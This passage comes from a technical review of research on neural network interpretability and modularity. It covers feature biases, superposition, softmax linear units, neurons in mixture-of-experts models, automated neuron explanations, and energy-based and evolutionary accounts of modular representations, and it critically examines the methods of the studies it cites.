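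The network used the hard feature despite its low variance. Lampinen and colleagues shifted the activations along the direction that separated a feature's two values. This reversed the network's answer for that feature without changing its other answer, except under extreme shifts of the hard feature. The hard feature needed smaller shifts than the easy one.

The imbalance also affected single units. In one network, the researchers examined all 64 units in the last hidden layer. The units that became most informative about the hard feature had started as the most informative about the easy one, and most units continued to vary more with the easy feature. Many units therefore varied with both features. Superposition is an unlikely explanation, because the layer had 64 units for only two features.

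### When the preference reverses

Simple features did not always explain more variance. The table shows which features did in some of the other experiments. A residual connection, which ResNets use throughout, adds a layer's input to its output.

| Network | Data or training | Favoured features |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, no residual connections | Images of one object | Colour |
| ResNet | Images of one object | Shape |
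| Both kinds of convolutional network | Images of three objects | Colour and texture over shape |
| Fully connected | SGD with dropout | Easy |
| Fully connected | Adam with moderate dropout | Slightly favours hard |

Both kinds of convolutional network learned colour first, so learning order can't explain why ResNets favoured shape. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that residual connections favour properties that spread over a large area of the image. The preference also depended on the data. When they reduced the number of possible answers for each property from ten to two, the ResNet's preference for shape weakened. When they then added two irrelevant objects to each image, it favoured colour and texture instead.

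The reversal under Adam appeared only at the end of training, and without dropout all the optimisers favoured the easy feature. Transformers trained on sequences of letters favoured simpler features just before the output at every dropout rate tested. They also represented a feature more strongly if it came earlier in the required output. In an experiment on English sentences, features with more possible values explained more variance.

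These are small networks trained on artificial data. Lampinen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fel and colleagues, which found that ResNets trained on ImageNet also tend to learn simple features earlier, and that these features tend to matter more to the network's decisions. Lampinen and colleagues doubt that researchers can correct for the bias in large models, because they would need to know all the relevant features in advance.

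### Broad labels and finer classes

Labels also determine which distinctions a network needs to make. A network that only has to recognise birds might learn what all birds have in common, or it might learn to recognise each kind of bird separately and then group them. *Probing clustering in neural network representations* (Nguyen and Kornblith, 2023) tested which of these happens by training networks on broad classes and looking for subclasses in the hidden layers.

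Their main data set contained 13 broad classes from ImageNet, such as birds, garments and furniture, each made up of four finer classes. The researchers trained the networks on only the broad labels, then clustered the images in each broad class by the similarity of their activations, without using any labels. One score they used to compare these clusters with the finer classes was purity, the proportion of images that belong to the most common finer class in their cluster. With four equally common classes, purity can't be lower than 0.25.

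The natural classes produced poor clusters, with a purity of only about 0.37 in a preliminary test on VGG-16. Nguyen and Kornblith then randomly reassigned the finer classes to broad classes, so that one broad class might contain a bird, a garment, a musical instrument and a vegetable. The clusters now matched the finer classes much better, in both VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Higher accuracy can't explain the improvement, because the ResNet's accuracy on the broad classes fell from 92.2% to 88.3%. Nguyen and Kornblith suggest that the members of a shuffled class have so little in common that the simplest solution is to learn separate features for each.

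However, shuffling also makes the clustering test easier, because a bird is easier to distinguish from a garment than from another kind of bird. The improvement tended to be largest near the end of the network, where the labels should have the most influence, which suggests that training also contributed. A fairer test would measure how well both networks separate the same pairs of finer classes.

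Training directly on the finer labels improved the clusters only slightly on unfamiliar collections, such as satellite images. The improvement was larger only for a collection of cat and dog breeds, many of which also appeared in the training data.

Architecture also mattered. The clusters usually matched the finer classes best at the end of ResNet-50, but at the first fully connected layer of VGG-16. A vision transformer's best layer gave worse clusters than ResNet-50's. The transformer's accuracy was 81.3% on the natural classes and 72.6% on the shuffled ones, about 11 and 16 percentage points below the ResNet's, although Nguyen and Kornblith describe the two architectures as performing similarly. They also trained the transformer with a different optimiser, so the comparison does not show that transformers are inherently worse at separating finer classes.

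Adding batch normalisation to VGG-16 moved the best clusters to an earlier layer without improving them. In AlexNet, batch normalisation had markedly reduced the number of concept detectors. These results are compatible because rotating the axes of a representation can change what individual units detect, but it doesn't change the clusters or the odd-one-out choices. Good clusters are therefore not evidence that individual units are interpretable.

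Networks trained with different random seeds usually grouped the images differently, even though their clusters matched the finer classes about equally well. The main exception was in the last layers of networks trained on shuffled classes, where the clusters were more consistent. A researcher who interprets the clusters in one network may therefore be describing groupings that would not appear if the network were trained again with a different seed.

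### Training on many tasks

A single task may require only one combination of the factors in the data, but training on several different tasks makes it useful to represent each factor. Johnston and Fusi (2023) report in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* that feedforward networks developed what they call abstract representations when trained on many tasks, whether the networks learned from correct answers or from rewards. These representations also helped the networks learn new tasks from few examples.

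Johnston and Fusi equate "abstract" with "disentangled". In an abstract representation, changing one factor shifts the activations in a similar direction whatever the values of the other factors. The representation need not have a separate unit for each factor. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, changing blue to red shifts the activations by (2, 0) for both squares and circles before the 45-degree rotation, and by (1.41, 1.41) for both after it. In either version, a classifier trained to read colour from squares would therefore also work on circles, even though the rotated units are polysemantic.

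A layer with one unit for each of the four objects would fail this test. Changing a blue square to a red one would change the activations of two units, and changing a blue circle to a red one would change those of the other two. These units would be easy to label, but a classifier trained on squares would learn nothing about circles.

This result is consistent with the theorem that unlabelled data cannot separate independent factors, because the tasks' answers and rewards provide extra information about the factors. A network trained on many tasks may still represent some factors more strongly than others. Hermann and Lampinen found that networks trained to report both an easy and a hard feature had representations very similar to those of networks trained on the easy feature alone.

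### Language models trained on simple stories

Eldan and Li (2023) used larger language models to generate TinyStories, a dataset of stories that use only words a three- or four-year-old would understand. They wanted to find out how small a model could be and still write coherent English. They also suggested that small models trained on these stories are easier to interpret.

In one of these models, which had a single layer, they found attention heads that focused on the previous word, the subject of a sentence or the main topic of the story. They also looked at which words most activated individual neurons, and found that some neurons responded to words with a particular role, such as the subject of a sentence or the introduction of the main character.

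Eldan and Li call this evidence preliminary and "by no means exhaustive". Finding some readable neurons is much weaker evidence than showing that a typical neuron is readable, because larger models may also contain some readable ones. Eldan and Li also attribute the benefit to the models' small size as much as to the stories. Simple text lets a very small model write coherently, and a model with one layer may be easier to study whatever its training data. Simple text could also help directly, because it contains fewer features to fit into each layer. Testing this would require training the same architecture on more varied text.

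Two papers from 2025 build on this work without confirming the claim. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) trains its models on TinyStories because they were expected to develop only fairly simple circuits, but it does not compare them with models trained on other data.

In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) found that 59% of the stories in TinyStories contain the phrase "once upon a time", so they generated a more varied collection of two million stories. The most common four-word phrase in the new collection appears in only 7.5% of stories. They report that models trained on it are more interpretable than models trained on TinyStories.

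The evidence for this comes from two one-layer models with 8 million parameters each. The models had no ordinary activation function, so the researchers could calculate from the weights how strongly each token promotes each possible next token. This gave a table of about 10 million entries for each model, and the researchers sorted the 10,000 most extreme entries into categories.

In both models, many of these entries joined two pieces of the same word, such as "complet" and "ing". The TinyStories model had more entries for pairs of whole words, and its strongest entry linked the start of a story to "once". Between 6% and 10% of its extreme entries involved stray characters that corrupted some of the stories, a problem the more varied collection did not have.

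These results show that repeated phrases and errors in the data leave visible traces in the weights, but not that either model is easier to understand. An entry that links "once" to "upon" is easy to read, and removing the stray characters makes the table tidier but may not make the rest of the model clearer. Finke and colleagues acknowledge that there is no good substitute for researchers' own judgement of how easy a model is to work with. They compared only one model for each collection, so the random seed could account for some of the differences.

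A stronger test would train several models on each collection and score their neurons with one of the measures described earlier. It would also match the models' performance in a different way. Repetitive stories are easier to predict, so two models with the same loss on their own training text may not be equally capable. The test text should also include more than children's stories, since narrow test data can hide polysemantic neurons.

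## Experiments that change the architecture of language models

Architecture is easier to isolate than training data, because researchers can replace one component of a language model and train both versions on the same text. Most of this work concerns the feedforward layers, which alternate with attention layers in a transformer. A feedforward layer multiplies each token's vector by a weight matrix to get the values of many hidden units, applies an activation function to those values, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. In language models, "neuron" usually means one of these hidden units.

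### How an activation function favours the unit axes

Most activation functions act on each unit separately, so their effect on a vector depends on its direction. For example, tanh turns (2, 0) into (0.96, 0), which has length 0.96. Rotating the input by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 1.41), which still has length 2, but tanh turns it into (0.89, 0.89), which has length 1.26. Tanh can also change the direction of vectors that lie between the axes. It moves (2, 1) from 27 degrees off the first axis to 38 degrees.

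A function that changes only the length of the vector treats all directions alike:

f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) · x/‖x‖

This gives both inputs of length 2 an output of length 0.96 and leaves their directions unchanged.

*The Spotlight Resonance Method* tested whether representations follow the activation function's axes when those axes are moved. It trained small autoencoders on images of digits and everyday objects, applying tanh along axes that differed from the unit axes. To rule out other influences, it used Gaussian starting weights, no normalisation or regularisation, and a form of SGD rather than Adam, which can create special axes of its own. The layer under study had no activation function just before it, so any clustering there had to come from the learned weights.

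The method rotates a direction through the plane of two axes and counts how many activation vectors lie within about 26 degrees of it. After training, the count peaked whenever the direction matched one of the activation function's axes. In a ten-unit layer, planes of random axes showed no such pattern, and planes of unit axes showed only one very small peak. Representations therefore aligned with the function's axes, and they would normally line up with units only because the function usually acts along the unit axes.

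In a follow-up, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, Bird (2025) removed the special axes by using the function of length described above. Representations tended to form separate clusters arranged around the axes with ordinary tanh, but tended to stay continuous with the function of length. Results with versions of leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values without removing them, supported the same conclusion. In preliminary results, clustering was associated with higher reconstruction error, so alignment with the axes might make reconstruction less accurate.

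Activations can cluster around an axis that has no clear meaning. One axis in the earlier experiments separated ships and aeroplanes from frogs, horses and deer, which might reflect a contrast between sky or water and woodland. But trucks fell on the same side as the animals. The author also picked this axis by hand, and some other axes showed no such pattern. These experiments used small image networks, so the effect on the interpretability of language models needs separate evidence.

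### The softmax linear unit

The activation function GELU multiplies each unit's input by a number between about 0 and 1 that depends only on that input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced it with a function that makes units compete:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The fraction is the softmax function, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. For the inputs (4, 2, 1), the shares are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Multiplying each input by its share gives the outputs (3.38, 0.23, 0.04). The largest input is twice the second largest, but the largest output is about 15 times the second largest.

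This penalises features that are spread over several units. An input of (4, 0, 0) keeps 96% of its length, while an input of the same length spread evenly over three units, (2.31, 2.31, 2.31), becomes (0.77, 0.77, 0.77) and keeps a third. A network can therefore transmit a feature more strongly by giving it its own unit.

With the new function alone, the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Adding layer normalisation after the function removed this loss in performance. Elhage and colleagues trained models with 1 to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters. At every size, the modified model performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times as large. Results on most separate tests were also similar, although the modified models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions.

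To compare how interpretable the neurons were, some of the researchers read text excerpts that strongly activated each neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron and called it interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. They rated 60 neurons from each version of the model at five sizes. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60% of neurons were rated interpretable with the new activation function, compared with about 35% with the usual one. At 64 layers, the figures were 42% and 33%.

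With 60 neurons per model, the standard error of a difference is about 9 percentage points, so the 64-layer result is compatible with no benefit. The four smaller sizes together include 240 neurons of each kind, so their 25-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the activation function may not be the only cause of the gap, because a 16-layer model with the extra normalisation and the usual activation function scored about halfway between the other two.

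### Features hidden by normalisation

The extra normalisation also makes the result harder to interpret. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean and rescales what remains, so it turns both (2, 1, 0) and (0.2, 0.1, 0) into (1.22, 0, −1.22). If the softmax shrinks a feature because it is spread over many units, normalisation can restore it whenever no strong feature is active. The softmax's denominator has no effect on the model's output, since it divides every unit by the same number and normalisation cancels that division.

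Elhage and colleagues suspect that the models have two kinds of features. Some line up with neurons and dominate the activations, while others stay in superposition and appear only as small values that the normalisation enlarges. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Unrelated text was much more common among weak activations after normalisation than before. The check was informal and not blinded.

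Someone who studied only the readable neurons could therefore think they understood the whole layer while missing features that the model needs. The recovery in performance also suggests that the model needs these features, because it came from a change that allows superposition to return.

Elhage and colleagues based their ratings only on strong activations, hoping that a neuron with one clear meaning at high activation would usually have one meaning overall. Their later experiments made this seem less likely, especially for designs that encourage strong activations to be monosemantic. The researchers now consider the ratings a poor guide for designing monosemantic models.

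### Routing tokens to experts

A mixture of experts changes which neurons process a token. In a typical design, each feedforward layer contains N separate networks, called experts. A small router network gives each expert a score for the current token, and the layer runs only the few with the highest scores. Its output is

y = Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is its routing weight, which is zero for every expert the router did not select.

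A mixture-of-experts layer is equivalent to one very wide layer in which most units are switched off. Each layer of the language model OLMoE-1B-7B has 64 experts with 1,024 neurons each, or 65,536 neurons. It uses eight experts per token, so 8,192 neurons are available at a time, the same number as in a feedforward layer of OLMo-1B, a dense model from the same family. OLMoE-1B-7B therefore has eight times as many neurons per layer to divide among its features, but uses the same number for each token.

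Routing tokens to different experts could reduce polysemanticity because each expert processes only part of the data. If one expert received only mathematical formulas and another only legal documents, no neuron in either expert would need to represent features of both subjects. But this works only if the router groups inputs that share features, since an expert that received a random eighth of all tokens would still process inputs containing nearly every feature.

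In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) cite toy-model work by Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) in which superposition decreased as routing became sparser. Herbst and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in large language models.

### Comparing neurons in experts and dense models

Herbst and colleagues studied six mixtures of experts and six dense models. They tested 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 properties of mathematical documents written in LaTeX, 20 properties of computer code and 10 simple properties of text, such as whether a token contains a digit. For each concept, they picked the k neurons whose average activation differed most between tokens with and without it. They then trained a linear classifier to recognise the concept from those neurons alone, with k ranging from 1 to 64.

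If a classifier that uses one neuron works almost as well as one that uses 64, the model probably has a neuron dedicated to the concept. Herbst and colleagues scored the classifiers with F1, which combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect classifier scores 1.

Single neurons in experts often scored close to the maximum, while single neurons in dense models scored much lower. The advantage was smallest for Mixtral-8x7B, which uses two of its eight experts per token, and larger for models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128. OLMoE-1B-7B also beat the dense OLMo-7B, which uses about seven times as many parameters per token. The two models have a similar total number of parameters, so total size alone can't explain the difference between them.

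However, the procedure favours mixture-of-experts models. Herbst and colleagues tested every expert in every layer and kept the best score for each concept. This gave OLMoE-1B-7B 1,024 chances to produce a good score (16 layers × 64 experts), while OLMo-7B had 32, one per layer.

They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. They started with 5,000 tokens per concept, so an expert in OLMoE would receive about 625 if the router spread them evenly. They held back a quarter for testing, which would leave about 156 test tokens per expert, compared with 1,250 for a dense layer. Scores from small samples vary more, so the highest of 1,024 scores is likely to be high partly by chance.

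Routing can also leave an expert with unequal classes, because the researchers balanced the classes before dividing the tokens among the experts. If 90% of an expert's tokens have the concept, a classifier that always predicts "yes" gets an F1 score of 0.95 without using any neuron. On a balanced sample, the same classifier would get 0.67.

These problems could also explain part of the trend with sparser routing, since the sparser models generally have more experts and send fewer tokens to each. A fairer test would treat a neuron's activation as zero whenever the router skips its expert, use the same balanced set of tokens for every model, and choose the best neuron on separate data. It would also show whether a neuron detects a concept wherever it occurs or only in tokens routed to its expert.

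Most of the comparisons are between models of very different sizes. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token, so matching models by parameters used per token pairs it with a much smaller dense model. All 12 are published models, and even models from one family can differ in training data and settings. A controlled experiment would train a dense model and several mixture-of-experts models on the same text, with several seeds each.

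### What experts specialise in

Researchers disagree about how routers assign inputs to experts. As Herbst and colleagues recount, some studies found experts for broad subjects such as biology or code, while Jiang and colleagues (2024) and Xue and colleagues (2024) found that routing depended mainly on individual tokens or syntax. If the second finding is right, the inputs sent to an expert may have little meaning in common.

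Herbst and colleagues argue that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. They automatically generated a description of each expert from 20 excerpts in which it contributed strongly to the residual stream. Most of the descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1 when used to distinguish excerpts that activated the expert from excerpts that activated other experts.

The failures show how a description can miss the variety in an expert's inputs. One expert was described as completing common abbreviations because 11 of the 20 excerpts contained "i.e.", but it also helped to complete "Answers", "jungle", file paths and web addresses. It seems to specialise in continuing certain short pieces of text, not in a subject.

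To test whether the descriptions identify what an expert does, the researchers took 30 experts in OLMoE and had a language model write new prompts in which a particular expert should promote a particular word. They checked the prompts by hand. In most cases, the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the word. OLMoE selects only eight experts per token, so this shows little more than that the router selected the right one. On prompts written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, while random selection would leave it out 56/64 = 87.5% of the time. Still, the router selected the expert more often on its own prompts than on the others, which is evidence that the descriptions predict routing.

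Herbst and colleagues also divided the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 groups and measured how far each expert's promoted words differed from the average for its layer. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 groups than with 10. They take this as evidence that experts perform narrow tasks. But using more groups tends to increase the measured difference whatever the experts do. For example, if one expert promotes "cat" where the rest of the layer promotes "dog", the difference disappears when both words belong to one group for animals. The result shows that experts distinguish between words within a broad subject, but it doesn't rule out experts that also specialise in subjects.

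### Routing by activation sparsity

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff et al., 2025) introduces MoE-X, a mixture-of-experts language model designed to make neurons easier to interpret. Its experts use ReLU, which makes many of their neurons output exactly zero. Its router estimates how many neurons would be active in each expert and favours the experts with the fewest.

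The router estimates how many neurons would be active in each expert, because routing is meant to avoid running every expert. It treats the inputs to an expert's neurons as draws from a Gaussian distribution, and calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ from the expert's weights and the current token. The expected share of active neurons is Φ(μ/σ), the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below μ/σ. An expert with 2,048 neurons would have about 325 active neurons if μ/σ is −1 and 1,024 if it is 0, so the router would favor an expert with the lower ratio.

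Yang and colleagues tested the design on models trained to predict the text of chess games. Chess is useful because the true state of the board is known after every move. Coverage is the F1 score of the best neuron for each property of the board, averaged over the properties. Reconstruction measures how well the state of the board can be recovered from all the neurons together. All the models in the table use about the same number of parameters per token.

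| Design | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Dense, softmax linear unit | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| PEER (mixture with very small experts) | 0.214 | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Monet (mixture designed for monosemantic experts) | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Switch (standard mixture) | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

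The softmax linear unit scored lower than GELU on both measures, although people had rated it favourably in 2022. This supports the later doubts about ratings of strong activations, but it isn't a direct replication because the two studies used very different data and measures.

Two of the mixtures also scored below the dense GELU model on both measures, so routing alone does not guarantee readable neurons. Yang and colleagues suspect that Monet does poorly because it calculates its routing scores from shared parts as a shortcut, which prevents its experts from working independently.

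The new router contributed little to MoE-X's results. With GELU experts and standard routing, reconstruction was 0.734. Changing only the router raised it to 0.740, changing only the activation function to ReLU raised it to 0.829, and changing both raised it to 0.840. Coverage stayed between 0.404 and 0.428 in all four versions. ReLU reduced the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166, but in the dense model it slightly lowered both reconstruction and coverage. Sparse activations may therefore help only in a wide enough layer. However, the table has only one result per design, so small differences could be due to chance.

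Width could also explain part of the mixtures' advantage. MoE-X has eight experts of 2,048 neurons each, or 16,384 neurons in total, while the dense models have 4,096. Coverage is based on the best neuron for each property, so a wider layer has more chances to score well. In preliminary tests, widening the hidden layer of an ordinary dense model also raised coverage, to 0.53 with 8,192 neurons. A narrower model with a sparse autoencoder and a similar total number of parameters reached 0.45. Training also differed, because MoE-X started from the weights of a trained dense model.

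On ordinary text, Yang and colleagues compared MoE-X with GPT-2, an older dense language model, by scoring automated descriptions of 1,000 randomly chosen features from each model. The small MoE-X scored about as well as a sparse autoencoder trained on the small GPT-2, and the larger MoE-X scored better. MoE-X's perplexity on one collection of web text was 19.4, compared with 22.8 for GPT-2 alone and 31.6 for GPT-2 with its activations replaced by the autoencoder's reconstruction. A readable layer has no reconstruction error because its neurons are part of the model. The comparison was uneven, however, because the small MoE-X used 180 million parameters per token and the small GPT-2 has 124 million.

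### Automated explanation scores and model size

The larger MoE-X scored better, so size itself may make neurons easier or harder to explain. An early study, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023), used GPT-4 to describe neurons in smaller models and scored the descriptions by simulation.

According to Bau Lab's research summary *Automated Interpretability*, the scores fell sharply as the model being explained grew. Larger models wrote better descriptions of neurons, but OpenAI's announcement of the study says that even GPT-4's were worse than those written by people. The announcement also says that training models with different activation functions improved the scores, which fits the idea that architecture affects readability. As with the softmax linear unit, a better score for a neuron does not show that the rest of the layer has become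 easier to understand.

By contrast, human raters in 2022 called about a third of neurons interpretable in ordinary models with 1 layer and with 64 layers. The two results can both be right, because the human raters considered only strong activations, whereas the automated scores also covered randomly chosen text. A neuron in a large model might have an obvious main meaning and many weaker responses that its description does not predict. It might also represent a more sophisticated concept that GPT-4 failed to describe, which would make the neuron harder to explain without making it more polysemantic.

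A layer whose neurons score low can still contain directions that are easy to explain. In layer 10 of one model, neurons had an average score of 0.147. Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that were easier to explain, and these averaged 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of the neurons. The search was designed to find high-scoring directions, so their high average does not show that the model uses them.

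The trend is the opposite for the latents of sparse autoencoders, whose scores rose with model size in Heap and colleagues' 2025 study, even in randomised models. The trend therefore depends on whether researchers describe neurons or latents, and on how they test the descriptions.

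## Theory and experiments on what makes networks modular

The designer of a mixture of experts divides the network into parts before training, but in an ordinary network any such division has to come from training. Researchers have proposed several causes, including the energy that activity uses, the way factors combine in the data, goals that change over time and a penalty on connections.

### Why separate units can save energy

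Neurons in the brain cannot fire at a negative rate, and firing uses energy. Artificial networks can have similar constraints, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number and training can penalise large activations and weights. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) proved that under such constraints, the code with the smallest penalty has each unit represent at most one factor. The proof assumes that the factors are independent and that each unit's activation is a linear function of them.

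Suppose two independent factors, x and y, are uniform between −1 and 1. Each unit must add a constant to keep its activation from going negative, so two units that each represent one factor would have activations x + 1 and y + 1. A unit's energy is its average squared activation, which equals its variance plus its squared mean. Each unit's energy is therefore 1/3 + 1, for a total of about 2.67.

If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, the units hold (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2 plus a constant. Each mixture can fall as low as −√2, so the constant must be √2 and the total energy rises to 2 × (1/3 + 2) = 4.67. In the earlier example of coloured shapes without a ReLU, rotating the units did not change the loss. Here the rotation leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged but increases the penalty on activity.

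For factors with variance σ² that range from −a to a, the lowest energy for a given set of weights is

(1 + a²/σ²) C + a² Σⱼ Σₖ≠ₗ |Mⱼₖ| |Mⱼₗ|

where Mⱼₖ is the weight of factor k in unit j, and C is the total variance of the activations. The proof holds C fixed, because otherwise the network could save energy by switching everything off. The second term is zero only if no unit responds to two factors. In the example, it is 0 for the separate units and 2 for the rotated ones.

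Whittington and colleagues trained linear networks with 188 hidden units on mixtures of six independent factors. The units separated the factors only when training required non-negative activations and penalized both activity and weights. In ReLU networks with five hidden layers, every layer separated the factors. When the researchers cubed the inputs, only the later layers did, presumably because the earlier ones had to undo the cubing first. Adding a ReLU to the code of a β-VAE also raised its mutual information gap on Shapes3D.

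A penalty on the sum of absolute activations (L1 regularisation) did not separate the factors. If activations can be negative, this sum averages 1.00 for the two separate units in the example and 0.94 for the rotated ones, so the penalty slightly favours mixing. L1 regularisation did make units more monosemantic in Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks, probably because each feature was usually absent. When only one feature is active, with strength 1, the sum is 1 if the feature has its own unit and 1.41 if it is spread evenly over two. Whether the penalty helps therefore depends on how often features occur together.

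### A correction to the theorem

A later version of the paper corrects its second theorem, which covers networks that must reconstruct mixed inputs. The published version omitted the assumption that the units are linear functions of the factors, and the theorem is false without it.

The counterexample uses four units, ReLU(u), ReLU(−u), ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v), where u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2. None needs a constant, because one unit in each pair represents the positive values and the other the negative values. Every unit mixes both factors, yet the energy is 2/3, half that of the best linear code with read-out weights of the same size.

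Replacing u and v with x and y gives an unmixed code that also has an energy of 2/3. So once a network can use pairs of ReLU units in this way, minimising energy no longer favours either code. The theorem therefore does not explain why experiments find separation in nonlinear networks.

### The range of the factors

Factors in real data are seldom independent. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) derives exactly when the most energy-efficient linear code separates them. This depends mostly on which extreme combinations of the factors occur.

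The coloured shapes illustrate this. Red and square are again coded as 1, and blue and circle as −1. The table compares the energy of one unit that holds colour + shape with that of two separate units, when the objects in the data are equally common.

| Objects in the data | One mixed unit | Two separate units |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| No blue circles | 1.33 | 2.67 |

With all four objects, the mixed unit needs a constant of 2 to avoid going negative for blue circles. Its activations are then 4 for red squares, 2 for red circles and blue squares, and 0 for blue circles. Without blue circles, it needs no constant and is active only for red squares. The separate units' total activity also falls, but by less, because one can respond only to blue objects and the other only to circles.

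The mixed unit can't distinguish red circles from blue squares, so the network still needs other units. But Dorrell and colleagues proved that if any mixed unit is cheaper than the separate units it could replace, the best overall code mixes factors in at least some of its units. For two factors, the best code keeps them separate only if

[min(w₁x + w₂y)]² + 2w₁w₂⟨xy⟩ > (w₁ min x)² + (w₂ min y)²

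for every pair of nonzero weights w₁ and w₂. Here ⟨xy⟩ is the average product of the factors. Each factor has a mean of zero, with its sign chosen so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum.

The condition holds whenever every combination of extreme values occurs, even if the factors are strongly correlated. By contrast, a VAE's objective can favour mixtures of correlated factors, as in the earlier example of size and brightness.

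The theorem assumes perfect reconstruction, so even a very rare combination can affect the best code. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, extremely rare combinations no longer affected it. In practice, a combination probably matters only if it is common enough for errors on it to raise the network's loss noticeably.

In one experiment with nonlinear networks, each image had a single bright pixel, and the network had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and its position within that region. When region and position were independent, a network with a ReLU and penalties on activity and weights represented them in separate hidden units. Removing extreme combinations of the two from the training data caused much more mixing than removing combinations where the region and position numbers matched. Correlations that left every combination possible also caused less mixing than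 removing the extremes. An autoencoder trained on realistic images showed a similar pattern, but it had a built-in method for encouraging disentanglement.

Grid cells are neurons in the mammalian brain that fire at regularly spaced locations. The theory may also explain why their firing patterns warped towards rewards in one experiment but continued to represent only space in another. Reward and location were correlated in both experiments, but only the first made some combinations of the two impossible. Dorrell and colleagues trained simulated networks to track reward and location, and the networks represented them in separate units until every training environment had its rewards in fixed places.

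### Changing goals and costly connections

Biologists have studied modularity by simulating evolution. A program makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those that best meet a goal. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* recounts that these simulations usually produce non-modular networks when the goal stays constant. Even a network that starts out modular soon gains connections that improve its performance but make it less modular.

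When the goal changed over time but kept the same sub-goals in new combinations, networks instead evolved a module for each sub-goal, and evolution quickly rewired the connections between modules after each change. For example, suppose there are two pairs of inputs, and the goal alternates between checking whether the inputs differ in both pairs and checking whether they differ in at least one. A network with a module for each pair only has to change how it combines the modules' outputs.

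Such changes can also make evolution much faster than under a constant goal. The early evidence came from simulations of logic circuits and RNA structure, which are hard to analyse mathematically. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) therefore built a simpler model that can be solved exactly and suggests a mechanism for the speed-up.

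Changing goals are one possible explanation for modularity, and specialization is another. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* proposes that modules evolve when one set of genes must produce new patterns of activity while preserving old ones, because a modular network can add a pattern without disrupting the others. The genes must work under different conditions, such as those in different parts of a body, but the goal need not change over time. Bacteria in changing environments tend to have more modular metabolic networks than bacteria in stable ones, but that correlation is compatible with both explanations.

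A third explanation is that networks evolve to be modular when selection penalizes each connection. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) reported this effect, and *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) built on it. In the later paper's simulations, networks evolved without the penalty did not become hierarchical, even when the task was hierarchical. Adding the penalty made networks both modular and hierarchical, and they performed better and adapted faster to new environments. Hierarchy helped them adapt even after the researchers controlled for modularity.

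Whittington and colleagues found that a penalty favouring sparse weights did not separate factors in trained networks. This may be because their inputs were already mixtures. If every input contains a little of all six factors, a unit that isolates one factor needs connections to many inputs, so the penalty discourages such units. The penalty is more likely to help when different inputs already carry different factors.

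### Training units to work in groups

Designers can also reward modularity directly. *Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs* (Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues, 2021) divides the units in each layer of a convolutional network into groups before training, then adds a penalty when units in the same group are active in different parts of an image. The penalty is a smooth version of one minus the intersection over union of the areas where two units are active.

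A second penalty encourages each unit to respond to one compact region. A third replaces ordinary weight decay with the sum of the groups' weight norms, where a group's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. This encourages the network to use fewer groups. For example, two groups with norms of 3 and 3 have a penalty of 6, while groups with norms of 4.24 and 0 have a penalty of 4.24. Ordinary weight decay would penalise both cases equally, because the sum of squared weights is 18 in each.

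Varshneya and colleagues tested the method on images of two coloured shapes. The 15 concepts to find were three colours, three shapes and their nine combinations. When the network only had to detect whether a square was present, its second layer had detectors for 14 of the 15 concepts with all three penalties, compared with 10 with ordinary weight decay. When the labels specified the colours and shapes of both objects, the network recovered the concepts very well with or without the penalties. Informative labels could therefore provide much of the same benefit as the penalties.

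The method also increased the number of concepts with detectors in most of the other tests. But these groups are modular only in what they respond to, because each still sends its output to every group in the next layer.

### Depth and connectivity

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied whether a different architecture would lead gradient descent to a better organised solution than in the skull networks described earlier. Their paper, *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, uses the same three Picbreeder images. They call a network compositional if it combines reusable parts that each have a stable meaning.

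They first kept the wiring of an evolved network, reset its trainable weights to random values and trained it with Adam. The trained network was partly organised, with many symmetrical units, but this result depended heavily on the training settings.

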